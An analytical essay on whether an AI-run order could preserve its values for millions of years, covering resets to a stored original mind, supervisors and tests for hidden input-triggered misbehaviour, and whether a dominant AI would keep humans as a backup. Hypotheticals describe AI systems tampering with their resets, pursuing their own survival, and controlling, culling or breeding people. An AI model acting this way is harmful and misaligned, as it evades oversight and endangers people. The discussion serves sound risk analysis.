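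Nobody designed these agents to keep a goal for centuries, so they are weak evidence about what a rich and careful institution could achieve. But they show why such an institution would have to check behaviour as well as files. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik thinks advanced agents would have strong reasons to preserve their goals, but that doing so in a complex or chaotic system seems very difficult.

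Error-correcting codes have the same limitation. They can repair flipped bits, but they can't tell whether a program that arrives intact is harmful. A virus scanner may catch the program, but it won't detect that an AI has drawn the wrong lesson from accurate data. Errors are harder to define at higher levels, and a corrector can't restore a correct state that nobody can specify.

An AI system may even be unable to track every physical effect of its own operation, because the tracking equipment would have effects too. But a system can last without correcting everything, just as a ship's crew has to repair leaks but not scratches. The "substrate-needs" argument is that small uncorrected effects could add up to something fatal, which remains an open question. A capable AI with the right goals would look for such dangers, but this doesn't help if its goals have already changed.

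### Resets, tests and mutual checking

Finnveden and colleagues propose correcting drift by returning to the stored original. The institution could often reset AI systems that do short tasks. Systems that need long experience could work under less experienced supervisors, which might not follow every detail but could still block anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it the relevant facts and ask for its judgement. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

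Resetting each generation of AI systems to a stored original stops errors in their values from accumulating, just as checking against a natural standard does for a machine that copies its own rulers. Suppose each generation has a 0.1% chance of a shift in its values. If every generation learns its values from the one before, the chance of reaching the 5,000th generation without a shift is 0.7%. If every generation starts from the stored original, a shift lasts only one generation, unless the shifted systems tamper with the original or stop the resets.

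But after a million years, a fresh copy would also need a long briefing on a world its makers never saw, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies the facts and arguments in different orders and letting them compare their conclusions. If the answer depends on the order, the process isn't reliable.

They also suggest asking less informed copies to review what better informed ones want to do. A strong objection may mean that the better informed copies have drifted, or that the summary left out a crucial fact. No general rule separates drift from learning, because only some goals allow for changes of mind.

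If the copies can't agree, the institution could choose an option that is safe but not the best, and avoid the question in future. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and new technology. This would make its values easier to preserve, but would also prevent the institution from discovering that they were wrong. Finnveden and colleagues add that free reflection might lead every institution to similar values, whatever values it started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different ones.

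The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises, but a system might misbehave only in situations that the testers can't create. For example, it might misbehave only after receiving the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it received an input of this kind, and would use tools that reveal its reasoning. They think that an institution willing to commit the resources could probably develop AI systems transparent enough for this, but they are far from certain.

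The power to reset AI systems is also a danger to the order. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees that digital error correction would make an AI-run order more stable than one that depends on human successors. But it notes that someone else might restart the AI to end an unwanted lock-in. The order would therefore have to protect its reset system as carefully as the stored mind.

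### Whether uniformity helps

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered groups made up of copies of a trusted mind. A fresh copy would replace each worker after a short time, before the worker's values could diverge. Members would be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, so the group would face less risk of coups and internal quarrels.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that this uniformity has drawbacks. Workers in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so the group may innovate less. Parts of a large system that adapt to local conditions may also develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson observes that both evolution and human organisations have been much better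 at getting small groups to share values than large ones. This is good evidence that sharing values on a large scale is hard for people and other animals, but weaker evidence that it is hard for minds that others can copy exactly and inspect.

Identical minds also share the same weaknesses. As with AI agents that vote, adding more copies helps against random drift, but not against a mistake that every copy would make. Such flaws matter more over long periods, because even very unusual situations have time to occur. They are hard to find by testing. A million copies working for a year gain a million years' experience of everyday problems, but only one year's experience of events that affect the whole world. Even after a thousand years without a failure caused by such an event, the true rate of these failures could still be as high as one every 330 years. Simulated histories could reveal more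 flaws, but only if they included the situations that trigger them.

One remedy is to give all the supervisors the same goal but build them in different ways and train them on different data. This would make shared flaws less likely, but separately written programs still make many of the same mistakes, as do language models from different companies. Supervisors with different designs might also interpret the goal differently. Finnveden and colleagues favour interpreting complex goals centrally, partly to avoid such conflicts, and suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

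The case for lock-in is therefore a reason to think that an order can last without diverse values, but not that it can last without diverse designs. Diverse values might still help, because people who want different things look for different problems. But supervisors who agree on what the order is for can also look for different problems if they have different jobs.

A society can also become more uniform without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a feedback loop in which people learn from AI that has itself learned from people. If they trust it too much, the whole population can become confident in a false belief. In real conversations with chatbots, conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions, which partly supports the hypothesis. This evidence doesn't show how long a society with uniform beliefs can last. A shared false belief about a danger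 it faced could even shorten its life.

### Decay, rivals and surprises

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely too, but Hanson says it "consistently rots."

*Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware and customers. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, so the program becomes harder to change. Reorganising it helps for a while, but people almost always end up replacing large programs. Hanson suggests that laws, firms and empires decay in similar ways, and asks whether a world government would too. If it did, it would be a single point of failure for the whole world.

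An order that stopped changing could avoid much of this decay, because the decay comes from repeated adaptation. But like the closed societies in Deutsch's argument, it would be badly prepared for new problems. It might also give up new technology before it could settle in space, and then it could not escape when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years.

An order that kept adapting could deal with more surprises, but it would be more likely to decay. Hanson asks whether a very simple and modular design would be enough to prevent this decay, and nobody has shown that it would. The proposal to store an original mind partly addresses the problem, since the order could replace everything else while keeping the original unchanged. But the original would still have to understand the increasingly unfamiliar system it was judging.

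Rivals could also force an order to change. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that technology could remove many causes of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations and natural disasters, but that competition between societies is less likely to disappear. That competition might still end if one power gained a huge lead, if the major powers divided up space by agreement, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. Forethought adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once almost nothing was left to discover.

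Finnveden and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assuming that one institution already dominates the world. It could then prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling space on their own. This assumption makes their claim easier to defend but also narrower, because the claim doesn't address whether any institution will become dominant. They admit that alien civilisations are an exception. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which is a serious objection to claims about trillions of years but hardly affects claims about millions.

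### From ten years to a million

An order could begin without the ability to last a million years and gain it later. A Forethought essay describes a government that can secure its power for ten years and uses that time to find ways to last another 20, then another 40, and so on. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the order has a 5% chance of ending in each one. The order would pass a million years in the 17th period, and its chance of surviving all 17 is about 42%. If the risk stayed at 5% per decade instead, its chance of lasting a million years would be less than 1 in 10^2,200.

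The difference comes entirely from assuming that the hazard keeps falling. The lifespans of past states do not show the hazard falling with age, but those states could not copy their rulers or inspect the minds of their officials.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If the chance is 1% per century, for example, the society has a 63% chance of entering one within 10,000 years. But this doesn't show that any state is stable enough to last a million years.

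An AI-run order can last millions of years only if every source of risk becomes very small. Error correction can make random damage to the stored files extremely rare. A flaw in how every copy judges new situations is a much more serious threat.

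## Whether a long-lived AI would need people or a living biosphere

An AI-run order that lasted for millions of years would not necessarily include any people. Some writers hope that it would keep them anyway, because it would be safer with them than without them. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to last to achieve them.
2. To last, it needs diversity and independent backups.
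3. People and other living things are diverse, and they fail in different ways from machines.
4. So the AI has a reason to keep them alive.

Step 1 is fairly safe to assume, since an AI that has stopped running can't do much to advance its goals. The other steps are weaker, and writers have given very different versions of them.

### Versions of the argument

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce. *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Butler and asks readers for other arguments of this kind. One reader had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought it would be very hard for machines to stop depending on living things entirely. Vinge also said that people would build intelligent machines again if the existing ones disappeared, which makes people "a kind of backup system".

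The essayist A. Nobody describes how people might serve as such a backup. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics but leave people unharmed, and people are good at improvising repairs. A. Nobody thinks an AI could probably manage without human caretakers, but sees this role as humanity's only realistic chance of surviving an AI devoted to a single task. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* makes a more hopeful argument, that people supply AI with electricity, parts and a variety of ideas, so a very capable AI would protect them from nuclear war and engineered viruses.

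In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) argues that an advanced AI would keep people for what they know rather than what they can repair. Autotrophs, such as plants, make their own food. Morris predicts that the AI would become a "superautotroph" with its own renewable energy and little reason to fight anyone for resources. Because nobody can tell from outside what another mind's experience contains, the AI could never be sure that it had replaced everything human minds contribute. It would therefore keep people as a precaution, and keep them free because coercion would spoil the knowledge it wanted.

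Other writers have addressed future AI systems directly, hoping that the systems will read their letters during training. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) offers about 40 arguments for sparing people, and *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) builds on them. Many of these arguments are unrelated to resilience, such as the argument that the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people. The most relevant one is that an AI can't easily undo an extermination but can change its mind later if it spares people. *Epistle to the successor*, a revision of the 2023 letter, asks for mercy on all life from Earth.

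In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller considers such practical benefits humanity's best hope of surviving an AI that doesn't share human values, and cautiously puts the chance of survival at 10% to 40%.

### What AI needs people for now

Today's AI systems would soon stop without people to run power plants, make chips and replace broken parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could do all this itself and keep growing even if everyone died. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and thinks it will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

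Lee's main reason is that robots are hard to maintain. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use. Much of the knowledge in chip plants is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a profit motive to train AI on this work, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

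If Lee's median is right, AI will need people for another 50 years, which is 0.005% of a million years. Unless self-sufficiency is impossible, AI's dependence on people gives it a reason to keep them only for a while. It is also a reason to want workers, whether or not they add any diversity.

### People as a backup

Suppose AI no longer needs human workers, but a disaster that stops every machine comes once every 100,000 years on average. The AI then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. If people could restart it after nine out of ten such disasters, its chance would rise to 37%. Even a very capable AI could therefore benefit greatly from a backup that fails independently of its machines.

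But people could also destroy the AI, for instance by building a rival. In this example, keeping people around would help only if they destroyed the AI less often than about once every 110,000 years. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* argues that free people would be a serious threat to any AI, and that their company and their skill at repairs might not be worth the risk.

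Vinge's argument has another gap. If people built new machines after a disaster, those machines might have quite different goals from the AI that had kept the people alive. People would then be a backup for AI in general, but not for that particular AI unless they were able and willing to restore it from its records.

Step 3 is also only partly true. A solar storm wouldn't injure people directly, but billions depend on electric pumps and refrigerated food. A large asteroid could threaten both people and machines. People are most useful as a backup against disasters that destroy electronics but leave enough food and water. Similarly, in the insurance hypothesis, a species is useful only against shocks that it survives better than other species do.

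### Cheaper substitutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if a superintelligence benefited from diverse advice, people wouldn't be the best source of it, because the superintelligence could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy. They point out that a person working with a chess program already plays worse than the program alone.

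Minds can differ a great deal and still fail in the same ways, as language models from different companies do. All the minds that one AI designed might run on chips from the same factories. They might also share a flaw that the AI couldn't see, whereas people's flaws did not come from the AI.

People also have an advantage over spare robots stored in a vault, because they heal, have children and grow food without chip factories. So they can remain available as a backup for thousands of years without depending on the industry that a disaster would destroy. Robots in a vault would slowly decay, and other machines would have to replace them from time to time. An AI might solve this problem by designing its own living repairers. Cotra thinks small, partly biological machines that copy themselves might make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do.

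These advantages matter only if the AI needs someone to act. If it only wants information, records may be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that superintelligences would study their own origins to learn what kinds of aliens they might meet. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that an AI could learn about rival AIs by watching how civilisations like ours create them. But the AI in that letter watches simulated people, and another commenter points out that detailed scans and blueprints of much of humanity would take few resources to store.

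The argument that extermination can't be undone has the same weakness. Miller, Häggström and colleagues themselves ask an AI determined to kill everyone to make sure first that it can bring people back. An AI that could do so could kill everyone and still keep its options open. One commenter, writing as an AI that cares nothing for people, replies that it would probably keep them while it was unsure whether they were useful, but that it wouldn't be unsure for long.

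Morris would object that nobody can know that a scan captures human experience. That may be true, but an AI that can't tell how valuable human experience is also doesn't know how much to give up for it. It would have the same uncertainty about the experience of bats, or of new minds it could create with the same resources.

Turchin answers that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. The bodies of everyone alive weigh less than a ten-trillionth as much as the Earth, so an AI would gain very little by using their atoms. If an AI controlled a galaxy and gave people a millionth of its resources, they would have the energy of 100,000 stars. But in the early years, when the AI has only the Earth, its main sacrifice would be leaving the planet fit to live on.

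### How many people, and how free

An AI with a good reason to keep people may still have reason to keep only a few. Beyman's counter-letter, also called *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, makes this point, accepting some of the arguments for preserving people but not for preserving anywhere near their present numbers. The writer A. Nobody expects an AI to keep as few caretakers as possible, control their births and raise them to fear life without it.

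A few thousand people might be enough to keep the species going for a long time, as the small populations of Channel Islands foxes suggest. But a few thousand people couldn't run a chip industry, so the AI would have to leave them spare machines and instructions, or keep far more people. It would also have to let them think for themselves, because people under too much control might be useless in an emergency, as A. Nobody concedes. To be a good backup for the AI, people might need some independence, though much less than most people want.

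*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* offers farm animals as an encouraging comparison, because people breed and feed cows, pigs and chickens instead of hunting them to extinction. The commenter who worried about free people replies that farms kill male chicks at birth because they can't lay eggs. An AI might likewise breed people clever enough to repair it but not to resist it.

The case for keeping wild nature as a backup is weaker still, because no other species could restart a power station. Machines also don't depend on plants, so they don't need pollination. This weakens Morris's comparison of people to bees, which matter to an ecosystem because of what they do rather than how clever they are. An AI that kept people would have to feed them, but that might take only a few crops and the microbes that support them. It could store the DNA of other species in case it needed them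 later.

### Whether AI might care about nature for its own sake

An AI might preserve people even if they were useless to it, much as people protect rare animals. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, mainly because they expect AI to end up with strange desires unlike ours. They add that people conserve species unevenly, campaigning for pandas but hardly noticing when the giant earwig died out. Many people would also happily alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer ate living animals. An AI with a similar drive to conserve might alter people too, for example by removing their loneliness or their music.

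One reply is that even a weak wish to preserve people could be enough for an AI to do so if it took very few of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that somebody would still have to work out how to make an AI care at all. Another reply is that if the AI also valued people as a backup, it would have a reason not to alter them much, because its changes could give them its own blind spots. But it could still remove traits unrelated to repairing machines, possibly including music.

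### Whether machines would make the Earth unlivable

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue almost the opposite of the hopeful view. They think that machines able to maintain themselves would eventually kill everyone, even if their makers had given them good goals. If they are right, an AI that wanted people as a backup couldn't keep them alive. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, and *The convergent dynamic we missed* sets it out in five premises:

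1. Parts wear out, so a self-sufficient AI has to keep making new ones.
2. Its parts and code vary, and some variants affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of themselves.
3. Those variants become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. Machines need different conditions from living things.
5. The AI can't detect and correct all the effects of its parts.

The planet therefore comes to suit machines and stops suiting life. Landry estimates that this would destroy ecosystems worldwide in less than 500 years.

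Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but premises 2 and 3 depend on how the AI makes its parts. Selection works only if variants pass on their differences. If a factory builds every part from the same stored plan, a flaw that happens to help one part isn't passed on to later parts. One commenter suggests that copies of an AI could keep comparing their software and shut down any copy that had changed. Ellen replies that such methods, like error-correcting codes, miss more ambiguous faults. An AI that learns also has to change its own code and plans, which allows new variants to arise.

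Premise 5 is true, but it isn't enough to prove the conclusion, because correction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose one part in a million is a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others. Without inspection, it will make up half of all parts after about 1,400 generations. If inspectors remove 2% of its copies each generation, it dies out. Ellen's best answer is that inspectors can remove only what they recognise, so the variants that spread will be the ones they miss.

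Premise 4 is the weakest. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, but people can work safely near a furnace that hot, and finished chips run well at temperatures that suit people. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and control temperature, but thinks they would miss countless subtler conditions. However, a condition that killed people would usually make some of them ill first. An AI that cared about people could watch for illness even if it didn't know the cause, though it might find the cause too late.

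Growth seems a more likely danger than hidden selection. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If machines on Earth increased this by 3% a year using nuclear power, then in just under 300 years their waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the surface would be roughly 50 °C warmer. Solar panels would add less heat but take light from plants. Morris's superautotroph has the same problem, because organisms that don't eat one another can still compete, as when a tall tree kills a seedling by shading it.

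An AI could foresee this danger and limit its growth. The commenter who suggested comparing copies adds that it could put most of its machines on other planets, switch to biological hardware or, as a last resort, shut itself down. Ellen replies that biological hardware would lack the abilities of standard machines, and that it would be reckless to count on an AI built under commercial competition to shut itself down. Competition could also make restraint harder once such systems were in charge. If two AIs started out the same size, and one grew by 3% a year while the other held itself to 2% for people's sake, the faster one would be about 19 times as large after 300 years.
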